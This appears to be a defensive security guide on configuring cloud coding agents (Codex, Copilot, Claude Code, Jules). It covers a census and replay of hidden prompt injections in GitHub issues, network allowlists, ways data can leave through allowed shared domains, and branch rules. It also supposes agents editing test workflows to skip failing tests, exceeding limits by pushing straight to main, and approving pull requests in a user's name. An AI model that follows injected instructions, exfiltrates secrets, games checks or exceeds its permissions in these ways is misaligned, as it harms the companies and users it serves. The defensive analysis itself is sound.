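To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo tested each one on five models, which played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The models could request commands, but the tools were simulated and nothing ran. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort new issues, a job for which a cheap, fast model is a natural choice. The other four models, three versions of Claude and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, followed none.

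Zero successful attacks in 43 runs doesn't establish that a model is immune. Even if the runs were independent trials, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. The attacks weren't fully independent, since 11 came from one account's repeated issue. Claude Opus also returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which blocked the attack but left the legitimate task undone.

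No attack succeeded after the HTML comments were removed, but the test's design made this nearly certain. Every attack was inside an HTML comment, so removing the comments removed the attacks. An action also counted as compliance only if the same model did not take it on the cleaned version. The result therefore supports GitHub's filter against injections hidden in HTML comments, but it does not show how models respond to visible ones.

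The census leaves out visible injections too, so GitLost's sales request might not have counted. It also excludes private repositories, commit messages, code, agents' instruction files and web pages that an agent fetches during a task. Its coverage of comments is thin, because in August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2% of the issue volume in the full collection. Finding no attacks in comments is therefore weak evidence that attackers avoid them.

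The screening could also have missed some attacks. The fast model in the first step was gpt-5.6-luna, which was the easiest to mislead in the replay. It was instructed to treat the hidden text only as data, but any attack that overcame this instruction would be missing from the count.

Nobody tested the attacks on the projects' real agents either. A real workflow might have stronger defences than the replay, or an older model and weaker defences. The model also gave only one response to each attack, so the replay couldn't test attacks that develop over several steps. The 19% is evidence that some of these attacks can work, but not an estimate of how often they do.

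### Does a low attack rate make the risk small?

The census found one attack per 3.3 million items. At that rate, a project that receives 1,000 issues, pull requests and comments a year would receive its first attack after about 3,300 years. Someone could reasonably conclude that the company should spend its time on ordinary bugs.

That calculation treats every project as an equally likely target, but 19 of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to six organisations: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic. Google's gemini-cli repository had four. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in sequence, and the latest of the four attacks was number 28,901, so the project had received at least one attack per 7,200 or so items, about 460 times the overall rate. This is an extreme case, chosen because attackers targeted it, but it shows that the average is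 a poor guide to how often a prominent project is attacked.

The denominator is also misleading. An injection can do harm only if an agent reads it, and the 142.7 million items probably include many that no agent ever read. The rate among items that agents did read could be much higher, but nobody knows how many such items there are.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack may resist similar ones. But posting another issue takes almost no effort, and a stolen token with write access could affect everyone who uses the project.

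Some of the evidence suggests a smaller risk. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour for testing, so at least some may have been research. Nakibly and Babo still count them because those services can receive real secrets. One account opened 11 of the issues in obscure repositories with at most nine stars each, mainly to get agents to promote its other projects.

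The low rate is therefore reasonably reassuring for a private project whose agent starts only when a colleague assigns a task, but much less so for a well-known public project whose agent reads every new issue and holds a valuable token. Nakibly and Babo recommend giving such agents only the secrets and write access the job requires, and never relying on a model's judgment alone to pass a security check. They would also filter hidden text by author rather than remove all of it, because projects increasingly use hidden text to instruct their own agents.

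The booking service can easily follow most of this advice. It should leave the write-access default on and give the labelling automation only the tool for changing labels. But automations use the repository's existing Copilot configuration, so a registry token in the Agents store would probably also be available to the labelling agent, which doesn't need it. If the company can't avoid storing the token there, it may be better to label issues by hand.

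## Setting network access

If an injection gets past these filters and the agent follows it, any stolen code or token still has to leave the sandbox, and the network setting is the main defence against that. The setting also controls whether the agent can install a new package, look something up or test against another company's service, so closing the network restricts ordinary work.

### Four different defaults

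| Product | During set-up | While the agent works | What the customer can choose instead | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Open | Off | An allowlist, with or without a limit on methods, or open access | 9 May 2026 |
| Copilot cloud agent | The firewall doesn't apply | Firewall with GitHub's recommended allowlist | A shorter or longer list, or no firewall | 25 August 2026 |
| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's "Trusted" list | The same list | No access, the customer's own list, or open access | 28 July 2026 |
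| Jules | Open | Open | Google's FAQ describes no restriction | 30 July 2026 |

Codex has the strictest default network access while the agent works, but not during set-up. Customers can turn on the agent's access for each environment, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. When OpenAI added this option in June 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "complex tradeoffs" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). OpenAI released a new version of Codex Cloud in autumn 2026, so customers should check the setting there rather than rely on the May default.

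If the network is open only during set-up, the booking service can install its packages and the agent still runs offline. But many package managers let a package run code during installation. Even with the agent's internet access turned off, a tampered package could read the registry token, which Codex has not yet removed, and send it out before the agent starts.

Claude Code applies one network level to both phases. Anthropic warns that if the customer chooses "None", the set-up script can't download packages either. Installing them at a looser level and then switching to "None" probably wouldn't help, because Anthropic rebuilds its saved copy of the environment when the allowed hosts change, and the script would then run again without a network.

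A Jules customer's main protection is to limit what the agent could leak. Google tells customers to be careful with outside packages and shell commands that could compromise their systems or data. This advice is reasonable but depends on people noticing the danger in time.

### How a proxy decides on a request

A program in the sandbox accesses the internet by sending requests to a host such as `registry.example.com`. Each request also has a path, which identifies a page or file on that host, and a method, which states the kind of operation, such as GET to fetch data or POST to send it. A firewall or proxy compares some or all of these parts with its rules, then forwards or refuses the request.

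The same allowlist entry can mean different things in different products. In Copilot, an entry for `example.com` also covers its subdomains, such as `files.example.com`. In Claude Code, the entry covers only that exact host, and the customer has to add a wildcard to include subdomains. Copying a list from one product to the other could therefore allow more or fewer hosts than intended.

Copilot also accepts rules for specific paths. If the booking company keeps its packages in one folder of a shared registry, it can allow that folder and everything below it while blocking the rest of the site. Codex and Claude Code use lists of domains, although Codex can also restrict HTTP methods.

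Most web traffic is encrypted, which hides the path and method of a request from a proxy that only forwards traffic. To filter by path or method, a proxy must decrypt the request, and programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real server's. Filtering only by domain is easier because the hostname is usually visible without decryption.

The rules also have to cover the scripts and other programs that a command starts. Otherwise, the command could avoid the rules by starting another program. OpenAI applies the rules this way in the version of Codex that runs on a developer's own computer.

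A request can fail even when the rules allow it. Anthropic warns that some package managers, such as the JavaScript tool Bun, don't work properly with its proxy. *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, describes a user's tests that could not reach the Alpaca API. Another user replied that requests made with Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, had to use the proxy explicitly. A further post reported connection failures in the agent phase even though internet access was on, the domain was allowed and all methods were permitted. Adding more domains would not have fixed any of these problems, so it is worth checking a program's proxy settings before widening the allowlist.

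### Why an allowed domain can still leak data

An allowlist restricts which services the agent can send data to, but usually not which accounts on those services. Cloud providers, code hosts and package registries keep many customers' content under a few domains, and almost anyone can open an account. If the agent can reach a storage service to fetch the company's test files, it may also be able to reach an attacker's storage there, because a domain-based rule applies to both.

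PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) points out that an injection can supply the attacker's own key for an allowed service. The agent then sends the data to a reputable company, but the attacker can collect it. Removing the customer's credentials from the sandbox would not prevent this.

OpenAI's preset allowlist, "Common dependencies", contains 71 domains, including those of GitHub, GitLab, Google and Microsoft's Azure cloud. PromptArmor reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger exfiltrated data from Codex through the Azure domain and that the attack still worked in May 2026. It adds that attackers know many customers use the preset, so an attack built around one of its domains could work against all those customers.

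PromptArmor, a security vendor, rates unrestricted access as critical risk, the preset as high and a customer's own list as medium. These ratings are judgments rather than measured rates, and the company benefits when customers worry about such attacks. Rehberger's demonstration is stronger evidence, though it doesn't show how often attackers use this route.

Claude Code's Trusted list has the same weakness. It covers package registries, storage at Amazon and Google, and the monitoring services Sentry and Datadog, which are designed to receive data from other people's programs. GitHub's recommended allowlist for Copilot mostly covers software downloads, including operating-system packages, container registries and the package registries of 12 programming languages. Many registries accept uploads from anyone with an account, so this list reduces the number of routes but doesn't remove them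 all.

An agent can also reach sites that aren't on the list if it takes over an allowed service that has its own connections. GitLab, a competing code host, warns that such an agent "borrows its connectivity". For instance, if the booking company allowed access to its build server, and that server could reach the whole internet, an agent in control of the server could too.

A stronger check would cover the account or repository as well as the domain. Anthropic's GitHub proxy does some of this by limiting a session's use of GitHub's API to attached repositories, so an injection would have trouble using the API to copy the booking service's code into an attacker's repository. But the proxy covers only GitHub, and each of the other services on the Trusted list would need a similar check.

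### What read-only methods prevent

Codex can limit requests to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods. A HEAD request returns a description of a file without its contents, and an OPTIONS request returns the operations a server accepts. The limit blocks methods such as POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which programs normally use to send, change or remove data.

Restricting the agent to read-only HTTP methods such as GET would stop an ordinary upload to an attacker's account on an allowed domain. It would also stop some mistakes, such as an agent deleting records through a web interface, if the service follows the usual conventions. A badly designed service might delete something in response to a GET request, which the proxy would allow.

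Read-only requests still carry information out. The program chooses the text in the path, any search terms and the headers (short notes that accompany a request), and the server's owner can record it. The method limit reduces how much fits in each request, so it protects a whole codebase much better than it protects a single password. A 40-character token fits in one request, while a 20 MB codebase would need about 10,000 requests of 2,000 characters each, which would be slow and fairly easy to notice.

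The limit also does little to keep out malicious content, since the agent can still use GET to fetch a tampered package or a web page containing a prompt injection. It blocks some harmless work too, because Git uses POST even to download a repository over HTTPS, and many services use POST for searches. If one of the booking service's packages came straight from a Git repository, the agent couldn't install it under this setting.

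### Copilot's settings and their gaps

Since July 2025, GitHub has let repository administrators allow additional hosts, turn off the recommended allowlist or turn off the firewall. On 3 April 2026, it gave organisations control over these choices (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). An organisation can turn the firewall and the recommended allowlist on or off for all its repositories, or let each repository's administrators decide. It can also add its own entries, which repository administrators can't remove, and stop them from adding more.

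By default, each repository controls its own firewall settings. An organisation that wants a firm limit has to force the firewall on and also stop repositories from adding their own allowlist entries. Otherwise, an administrator could keep the firewall on and still allow almost any domain. Central control will slow down teams with unusual needs, since they will have to ask for each new address.

Anthropic gives organisations less control over network access. An organisation's administrators can share an environment with a chosen network level, but members can still create and use personal ones. Anthropic has no allowlist that covers every environment in an organisation.

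When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning helps identify which domain a failed installation needed. Allowing every address that appears in a warning is risky, though, because some blocks may have stopped a leak.

GitHub states three limitations of the firewall:

- It covers only programs that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It doesn't cover MCP servers or programs that the set-up steps start.
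- It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment.
- Sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

GitHub concludes that the firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

The gap for MCP servers matters whenever a tool can send information elsewhere. If the booking company connected its chat service through an MCP server, the agent could post code there even if the service wasn't on the allowlist. Anthropic's MCP connectors also bypass the session's allowlist, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. With network access set to None, Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's model service and use the GitHub proxy. The customer has to choose connected tools separately from network addresses and remove any tools the task doesn't need.

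Set-up steps can leave a similar opening. Suppose one of them starts a small web server for testing and leaves it running. The firewall doesn't cover that server, so if it can forward requests, the agent might be able to send data out through it. A test database that accepts connections only from the same machine and makes none of its own wouldn't create this problem.

GitHub publishes no figure for how often attacks get past the firewall. The firewall probably works best against mistakes and simple injections, which don't try to avoid it. An attacker can learn from GitHub's documentation which routes it doesn't cover.

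Copilot code review, which comments on pull requests, also has network access. GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) announced on 17 July that the reviewer would run behind a firewall by default. This firewall has its own settings, so tightening the coding agent's firewall doesn't affect it.

Neither firewall works on customers' own runners, so customers who use such runners also have to keep up with changes to the hosts that Copilot needs to reach. GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026) gave two weeks' notice of one such change in February.

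When GitLab's agent sandbox couldn't start, the agent ran without it, the network rules didn't apply, and the job log showed only a warning. Since version 19.6, customers can make the job fail instead. This is safer, but a configuration mistake then means lost work.

### Private networks

An agent might reach private networks as well as internet addresses. In October 2026, Tailscale, whose software connects machines in a private network, reported that the new Codex Cloud could join its customers' networks. The agent can then use internal services and test systems without customers having to make them public. In early December, Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* mentioned access to private databases as one use.

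Tailscale warned that Codex could by default reach nearly everything on such a network. Connections are mostly limited to web traffic, although other programs can use Codex's proxy. Nothing on the network can open a connection to the agent's machine. Some internal services accept changes without a password because their owners trust everyone on the private network, and these limits wouldn't protect them.

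Tailscale recommends labelling the agents' machines and the services they need, then writing rules that allow connections only between them. It also advises setting an expiry date on the agents' keys and recording the traffic if the company's plan allows it. The booking service should leave this feature off because its agent needs no internal system.

### The booking service under four settings

Codex offers all four main choices, so it can illustrate them. Suppose the agent has to fix the cancellation bug, add a public calendar package, read the payment provider's current refund documentation and run a test refund on the provider's practice system. The set-up script has already installed the service's existing packages.

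| Setting | What works | What fails | How data could leave over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Cancellation fix, with tests on a local database | Calendar package, refund documentation, test refund | No direct route from the agent's commands |
| Narrow allowlist with read-only methods: the public registry and the provider's documentation site | Cancellation fix, calendar package, refund documentation | Test refund | Small amounts of data inside requests to the allowed hosts |
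| Preset allowlist with all methods | Cancellation fix, calendar package | Refund documentation, test refund | Uploads to other people's accounts on shared services |
| Open, with all methods | All four jobs | None | Requests to any public server |

Turning off network access removes the agent's direct route out, but the test workflow later runs the agent's code on machines with their own network access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a similar risk on a developer's computer, where an agent without network access could alter an installed package that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Network settings also don't stop the agent from copying private data into a pull request, which publishes the data if the repository is public.

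The narrow allowlist adds two useful capabilities at a fairly small risk. An attacker who made the agent hide a token in a request to the documentation site would still need a way to see that request. The registry's risk is harder to judge because strangers publish packages there and may be able to see some download data.

OpenAI warns that finding the domains a narrow list needs may involve "some trial and error". For example, Python's main registry keeps its index on one domain and the package files on another, so installation would fail if the list included only the first.

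The preset is a poor fit for this company. It opens 71 domains, several of them shared by huge numbers of customers, but the payment provider isn't among them. Adding the provider would cover the company's needs but leave dozens of unnecessary domains open. A preset makes more sense for a team that works in many programming languages and would otherwise spend its time maintaining lists.

Even open access wouldn't let the agent download a new private package, because Codex has already removed the registry token.

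The test refund needs POST, so the company has to permit all methods for that job. Codex configures access separately for each environment, and PromptArmor recommends a new environment for each use. The company could create an environment for the refund test that reaches only the provider's practice system, with a test key that can't move real money. An attacker with an account at the same provider might still be able to receive data there, but the agent couldn't upload to any other service.

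### Is open access worth the risk?

One reason to give an agent open network access is that its model's knowledge may be out of date. For example, a payment provider may have changed its interface since the model was trained. Without current documentation, the agent could write refund code for the old version. It might also write tests that imitate the old version, and the code would then pass those tests but fail for customers.

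Integration tests, which run code against the real services it depends on, can catch errors caused by misunderstanding how those services behave. An imitation of a payment provider can't reveal these errors, because it behaves only as its author expects. Punto Informatico reports that Codex Cloud can now open a web application in a browser, reproduce a bug and check the fix. If a booking page loads its payment form from another company's site, the agent will need access to that site to test the page properly.

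Restrictions also waste time when an installation fails, the agent tries other ways to get the package, and a developer eventually has to change the allowlist and repeat the task. When the access setting disappeared for some subscribers, one wrote in the forum thread *Codex missing internet access controls* that Codex was "pretty useless" without the internet. A few complaints like this show that restrictions cause problems for some users, but not how many tasks fail because of them.

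One argument against open network access is Willison's "lethal trifecta". Open access gives the agent a way to send information out. It also makes the agent more likely to encounter malicious instructions, because it can read any web page and anyone can write one. OpenAI also warns that an agent with internet access may bring in malware, vulnerable code or material with licence restrictions. Open access makes mistakes more dangerous too, because the agent could reach other companies' servers.

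As a rough estimate, suppose the booking company runs 1,000 agent tasks a year and open access saves ten minutes on one in five. That saves about 33 hours a year, or $2,000 at $60 an hour. If a leak would cost $200,000, open access is worth it only if it raises the yearly chance of a leak by less than one percentage point.

Nobody has a reliable figure for that increase, and it can't be estimated from the census of hidden injections, which didn't measure what agents did or which networks they could reach. A narrow allowlist would also recover part of the $2,000, so the risk of full access should be weighed only against the remaining savings. A team that spends hours on failed integration tests could reach the opposite conclusion from the same calculation.

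Open access is easiest to justify for public code in a sandbox without secrets, because there is little to steal. PromptArmor makes a similar exception for environments that contain nothing sensitive. The customer still has to watch for malicious packages and injected code, but those risks also exist with an allowlist.

The booking service's code is private, so the company should keep Codex offline for the cancellation fix and use separate environments with narrow allowlists for the refund work. With Copilot, it can turn off the recommended allowlist and add only the registry and payment addresses it needs, though GitHub's settings don't let it restrict HTTP methods. With Claude Code, it can choose "Custom" and leave out Anthropic's default list.

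Anthropic also describes network secrets, which a session can use without having access to their values. Where these are available, the registry token would be better stored as a network secret than as an environment variable.

Jules has no comparable way to restrict network access. The company could still use it for a public code library, or for private code whose exposure it could tolerate, but the repository would have to contain nothing the company needs to keep secret.

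## Confining changes to a branch and a pull request

Even with strict network limits, the cancellation fix has to leave the sandbox. The agent or its vendor pushes it as commits to a branch on the code host. If the agent can push to the default branch, the booking service's deployment workflow may release code that nobody has read. The vendor can prevent this by limiting where the agent can push, and the company can prevent it with branch rules on GitHub. Products differ in how much of this they leave to the company.

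### How each product hands over its work

For a new task, GitHub gives Copilot a fresh branch whose name starts with `copilot/`, and the agent can push only to that branch. If a developer mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, Copilot can push to that pull request's branch instead. This is normally one person's feature branch, so a bad push would affect only that person's work. But some teams open pull requests between long-lived branches, such as from "main" to "production" for each release. Based on GitHub's description of the limit, mentioning Copilot on such a pull request would let it push to "main" unless a branch rule prevented it.

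Copilot's pull requests start as drafts. Nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it as ready for review, and Copilot can't do that itself.

With Codex, nothing reaches the code host until the user opens a pull request. When the agent's internet access is off, its commands can't contact GitHub, so the push presumably comes from OpenAI's service. OpenAI's description of cloud tasks doesn't specify which branches that service can update or who is listed as the pull request's author. The listed author affects who can approve the work, so it's worth running a trial task to find out.

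Claude Code pushes its branch to GitHub whenever it reaches a stopping point. According to Anthropic, the user then looks at the diff and clicks a button to create a pull request or a draft pull request. Tasks that run on a schedule or in response to an event can open one without that click. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool starts a task when errors pass a threshold, and Claude Code investigates and opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix. This workflow requires GitHub. Customers can upload a GitLab repository to a session, but an Anthropic-hosted session can't push the results back.

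Jules also shows a diff, but the diff doesn't show which branches Jules could push to, and Jules's limits are unconfirmed. A company that wants to use Jules should try one task on a throwaway repository and check which branch appears, who opened the pull request and whether that person can approve it.

An unread Codex diff stays with OpenAI, whereas Copilot and Claude Code push their work to the company's repository before anyone has read it. Colleagues can then fetch the work, and the push may start a workflow. The advantage of pushing early is that colleagues can see what the agent is doing and the work survives if the session ends.

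### Three places to stop a push

The agent's own permission rules can block the push command before it runs. If the command runs, a proxy or a restricted credential can block the push. If neither does, the code host can reject it.

Copilot's credential enforces its one-branch limit. A customer who runs agents in their own sandboxes can block pushes earlier, in the network policy. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for its OpenShell software, the default policy blocks Claude Code's push, and the user then adds a policy that grants access to one repository.

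These limits need no setup in the repository. Copilot's limit also protects colleagues' feature branches, which most companies don't set rules for. But a limit on the agent's usual way of pushing code doesn't cover other ways. If someone stores a personal GitHub token in the agent's environment and the network setting allows GitHub, the agent may be able to push with that token instead. The vendor can also loosen the limit later, and the customer may not notice.

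GitHub checks branch rules on every push, whichever program or credential is used. But someone has to write the rules, and they protect only the branches they name. They also don't apply to accounts with permission to bypass them.

*Branch Protection*, from the code host code.storage, describes a combination of the two. The host puts the rules in the signed token that a program uses to log in, so a customer can give an agent a restricted token and a developer an unrestricted one for the same repository. This suits agents well because the limit doesn't depend on who started the task. However, an agent that obtains an unrestricted token has no limit.

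### Anthropic's change of wording

Anthropic has documented two different limits for Claude Code on the web. As of 8 June 2026, its listed security controls included restricting a session to pushing only to its current working branch, and Anthropic repeated this on 28 July in its guide to cloud environments. Under that limit, Claude Code resembled Copilot, and a customer with no branch rules still had some protection.

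By 22 November, Anthropic had rewritten the guide to state that its GitHub proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update", and it told customers to set those limits with branch rules. The proxy still rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, such as a tag (a label that many projects use to mark releases). Two days later, the security page had the same description. GitHub decides which branches a session can update by applying the repository's rules to the GitHub access that the user connected. Anthropic warns that a rule won't stop a push if this access can bypass it.

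The two most recent pages agree, so customers should plan around the November version. The documents don't show whether Anthropic loosened the proxy between July and November or corrected an incorrect description. Customers who relied on the old wording have the same problem either way.

Unattended tasks have changed in a similar way. In early June, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described a default that limited them to branches whose names began with `claude/`. Customers could lift this limit for a repository with the "Allow unrestricted branch pushes" setting. In November, Anthropic still wrote that Claude creates such branches for its changes, but no longer listed a branch setting among the things that determine what a task can reach. Unlike a limit, a naming habit doesn't prevent the agent from using other branches.

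### What can happen in an unprotected repository

Suppose the booking service has no branch rules, and a developer asks Claude Code to fix the cancellation bug and get the fix live today. The agent could reasonably decide that the quickest way is to commit to "main" and push. GitHub would accept the push, and the deployment workflow would probably release the change, since workflows that run on merges usually run on any push to the branch. The test workflow runs on pull requests, so it would never start.

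Even when the request doesn't mention speed, the agent may commit straight to "main" if the company's early instructions for contributors told everyone to do so and nobody has updated the file. OpenAI's model did something similar when it prioritized NanoGPT's submission instructions over its user's.

Claude Code's auto mode wouldn't prevent this push. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier allows pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, including the default branch. An earlier set of default rules, which Willison reproduced, blocked pushes to the default branch because "this bypasses pull request review". Later versions permitted routine pushes there, and version 2.1.211 extended the permission to every branch. A team that chose auto mode under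 the earlier rules has therefore lost this protection without changing any setting.

The new default is understandable, because many people who work alone commit directly to their default branch and would be annoyed by a tool that refused to. But it is a bad fit for a company whose default branch deploys to customers.

The classifier still blocks force-pushes, commits that contain secrets, and changes that would send secrets out of the repository when a workflow runs them. It also checks pushes to branches with names such as "production", "release" or "gh-pages" more closely, because pushing to them often publishes something. The booking service publishes from "main", so pushes to its riskiest branch don't get this closer check.

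The company can add its own rule in plain English, such as "never push to main", and choose from several strengths that Anthropic offers. A user can override a "soft" rule by specifically asking for the action, and a developer can override it in their personal settings. Neither can override a "hard" rule. When the company adds a hard rule, it has to keep a placeholder for Anthropic's defaults in the same list, or the new rule will replace the built-in rule against exfiltration.

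Even a hard rule depends on a model recognising that it applies. Claude Code's permission rules are firmer, because the program checks them before it consults the classifier. They can make the agent ask before every push, or forbid pushing. But they match the text of a command, and the agent has other ways to push. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web for a bit* reports that cloud sessions come with GitHub tools the user hasn't set up, and concludes that blocking the push command may not stop every push. The post adds that an agent that can't push at all is useless for this kind of work.

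The weakest option is to tell the agent in conversation not to push until someone has reviewed the work. The classifier enforces such requests, but Claude Code summarises long conversations to save space, and the summary may omit the request. Cloud sessions start summarising before the available space is full, so this could happen earlier than a user expects.

Users can also choose "Accept edits" mode, in which Claude makes changes and pushes a branch without stopping for approval. The classifier that blocks force-pushes is part of auto mode, and Anthropic doesn't list force-pushes among the pushes its proxy rejects. A company using "Accept edits" should therefore assume that only GitHub's rules protect the branch's history.

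### Who can approve the agent's work

If a branch rule requires a pull request, the fix must meet the conditions for merging before it can enter that branch. The most useful condition is approval by a second person, so it matters who counts as the first.

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. For ordinary work, this is enough to ensure that the author and reviewer are different people. For example, if Ana, one of the booking service's three developers, writes the cancellation fix by hand, one of the other two, Ben or Carla, has to approve it.

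GitHub bars the person who asked Copilot to create a pull request from approving it. The commits name Copilot as their author, so if GitHub checked only the author's name, the requester could approve and merge the work with no colleague involved. The record would still show an author and a separate reviewer.

The bar covers the most common case, but GitHub describes it narrowly. The table applies the published descriptions to several situations.

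| How the work came about | Whose work it counts as | Can Ana give the required approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana writes the code | Ana's | No |
| Ana asks Copilot to create the pull request | Copilot's, at Ana's request | No |
| A Copilot automation that Ana created opens it | Ana's | No |
| Ana's comment starts an automation that Ben created | Ben's | Probably |
| Ana asks Copilot to add code to Ben's pull request | Ben's, with Copilot's additions | Probably |
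| Ana's scheduled Claude Code task opens it | Ana's | No |
| Ana opens it from Codex | OpenAI doesn't specify | Only a trial will show |

In both "probably" rows, Ana shapes the code but isn't the person GitHub bars from approving it. The risk is fairly small when she adds a few lines to Ben's work, since Ben wrote the rest and will see her additions. It is larger when her comment contains the whole request and Ben only set up the automation months ago. The company could agree that whoever asks an agent for a change never approves it, but GitHub may not enforce that agreement. When Ana asks Copilot directly, its commits name her as co-author, so a breach would be easy to find. When Ben's automation does the work, GitHub attributes it to Ben, so a colleague would have to trace it back to Ana's comment.

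Copilot can't approve or merge pull requests, but Claude Code might be able to. Anthropic's proxy sends the agent's requests to GitHub with the user's real credentials, and Anthropic doesn't mention approving or merging among the requests the proxy refuses. If Ben runs a scheduled task that reviews new pull requests, the task might be able to approve Ana's fix in Ben's name. GitHub would then count one approval from a second person, although Ben hadn't looked at the code. The company should instruct such tasks to leave comments only, and check in a test repository whether an approval would go through.

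### Branch rules for the booking service

GitHub has long reserved branch rules in private repositories for paid plans, so the company should first check that its plan enforces them. It should then set these rules for "main".

| Rule | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Every change needs a pull request | An agent or developer pushing straight to the live service | Pushes to all other branches |
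| One approval from someone other than the author or requester | One person releasing an agent's work alone | A careless approval |
| New commits cancel earlier approvals | An agent adding code after the reviewer has finished | A reviewer approving again without rereading |
| The test workflow must pass | Merging code that fails the tests | Merging code whose faults the tests miss |
| No force-pushes | Anyone replacing the branch's history | Bad commits added in the normal way |
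| No deletion | Anyone removing the branch | Deletion of branches without this rule |
| Named owners must approve changes to workflow files | A change to how the company tests or deploys slipping through with other edits | An owner approving a harmful change |
| No bypass for the agent or any account it uses | The agent ignoring all the rules above | An administrator changing the rules themselves |

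A force-push replaces the history of a branch on the code host, whereas an ordinary push only adds to it. An agent might force-push just to tidy up its commits, but on "main" this could erase colleagues' recent work. The company could often recover the lost commits from developers' own copies, but only after somebody noticed they were missing.

The rule on new commits matters more with agents than with people because an agent may keep working after the review. Claude Code's auto-fix feature watches a pull request and, when a test fails or a reviewer comments, pushes a fix if it judges the fix to be clear. Without the rule, Ben could approve the cancellation fix at noon, Claude could push another change at one o'clock, and Ana could merge both at two. The rule prevents this, but Ben has to return to the pull request after every small correction. He can reduce the number of repeat reviews by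 waiting to review until the tests have passed.

Requiring owners to approve changes to workflow files also protects the test rule. When a pull request changes the test workflow, GitHub normally runs the changed version on it. An agent that couldn't get the refund tests to pass could edit the workflow to skip them, and the required check would then succeed. GitHub reads the owners' names from the CODEOWNERS file on the branch the pull request would merge into, so a pull request can't avoid the owners' approval by deleting their names. But one pull request could delete the names and, once that merged, a second could change the workflow, so changes to CODEOWNERS should require the owners' approval too. The simplest way is to keep the file in the `.github` folder, where the workflow files already are, and give the whole folder the same owners.

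The company should name at least two owners, because if Carla were the only one, nobody could approve her changes to the deployment workflow. A large company may prefer a dedicated team, but if there were too many workflow changes to review, the team would become a bottleneck and its members might start approving changes without reading them.

Ownership rules apply only at the merge, so an agent can still push a changed workflow file to its own branch. When users connect Claude Code from a terminal, they provide a GitHub token, and GitHub can refuse pushes that change workflow files if the token lacks the workflow scope permission. Anthropic's set-up command warns about the missing scope and explains how to add it. The booking service's token should not have this scope, because the cancellation fix does not require changes to workflow files and a developer can edit them by hand.

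These rules don't protect colleagues' feature branches from Claude Code. The company could forbid force-pushes on every branch, but developers often have legitimate reasons to force-push to their own branches, such as combining small commits before a review. Since Claude Code uses a developer's account, GitHub's rules can't easily block the agent's force-pushes while allowing the developer's. The developers may reasonably accept this risk if they push often and keep local copies.

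A developer who works alone can't get an independent approval, but can still require a pull request and passing tests without requiring approval. That would stop an agent from accidentally pushing to the live branch and would show the developer a diff before each release.

### Whose permission to bypass counts

Companies often let administrators bypass branch rules so that they can repair the live service in an emergency. GitHub's older branch protection allows this by default. Its newer rulesets exempt only the people, teams and apps on a list.

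For Copilot, the company only has to make sure that the agent isn't on the list, because Copilot works under its own identity.

Claude Code has the permissions of whoever connected it. If Carla is an administrator who can bypass the rules on "main", so can every session that uses her GitHub access. The same rules therefore stop Ana's agent but not Carla's, and neither session shows this difference in advance. This is a poor arrangement because the people with the most powerful accounts may also be the first to try new tools.

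How the user connects GitHub affects which repositories this reaches. A terminal connection covers every repository that the user's token can access. As of September, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* described the same reach for browser connections and advised customers to restrict access on GitHub. By late November, Anthropic required its GitHub app to be installed on a private repository before a browser-connected session could work there. This narrows the reach for browser users, but Carla can still bypass the rules in any repository where the app is installed.

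The company could create a separate GitHub account for the agent, with write access and no bypass rights. This solves Carla's problem, but pull requests would name the shared account as their author, so Ana might be able to approve work she had requested through it. GitHub solved this problem for Copilot.

It is better for Carla to use an ordinary account for daily work and Claude Code, and a separate administrator's account that she keeps for emergencies and never connects to an agent. Her sessions would then be subject to the same rules as Ana's, and GitHub would still identify her as the author. She would have a second login to protect, which is a modest burden for a team of three developers.

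### What a revert can undo

If the merged fix turns out to be wrong, the company can revert it. Git adds a new commit that undoes the earlier changes and keeps both commits in the history. On GitHub, a button on the merged pull request opens a second pull request with the reversal. Merging it starts the deployment workflow, which redeploys the old code. If later work changed the same lines, a developer has to resolve the conflict by hand.

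The reversal also has to pass the merge gate. This takes minutes on a weekday, but on a Sunday night Carla may not find anyone to approve it, which is a fair reason to have the emergency account. Some hosting services can also switch back to the previous release without a new merge, leaving time to fix the repository.

Reverting a change restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code has already done. Suppose the fix frees time slots that customers still have booked. If the service takes 40 bookings an hour and the error lasts three hours, the company has about 120 new bookings to check for clashes, and some customers will already have received confirmations. A wrong refund is even harder to undo, because the company has to ask for the money back.

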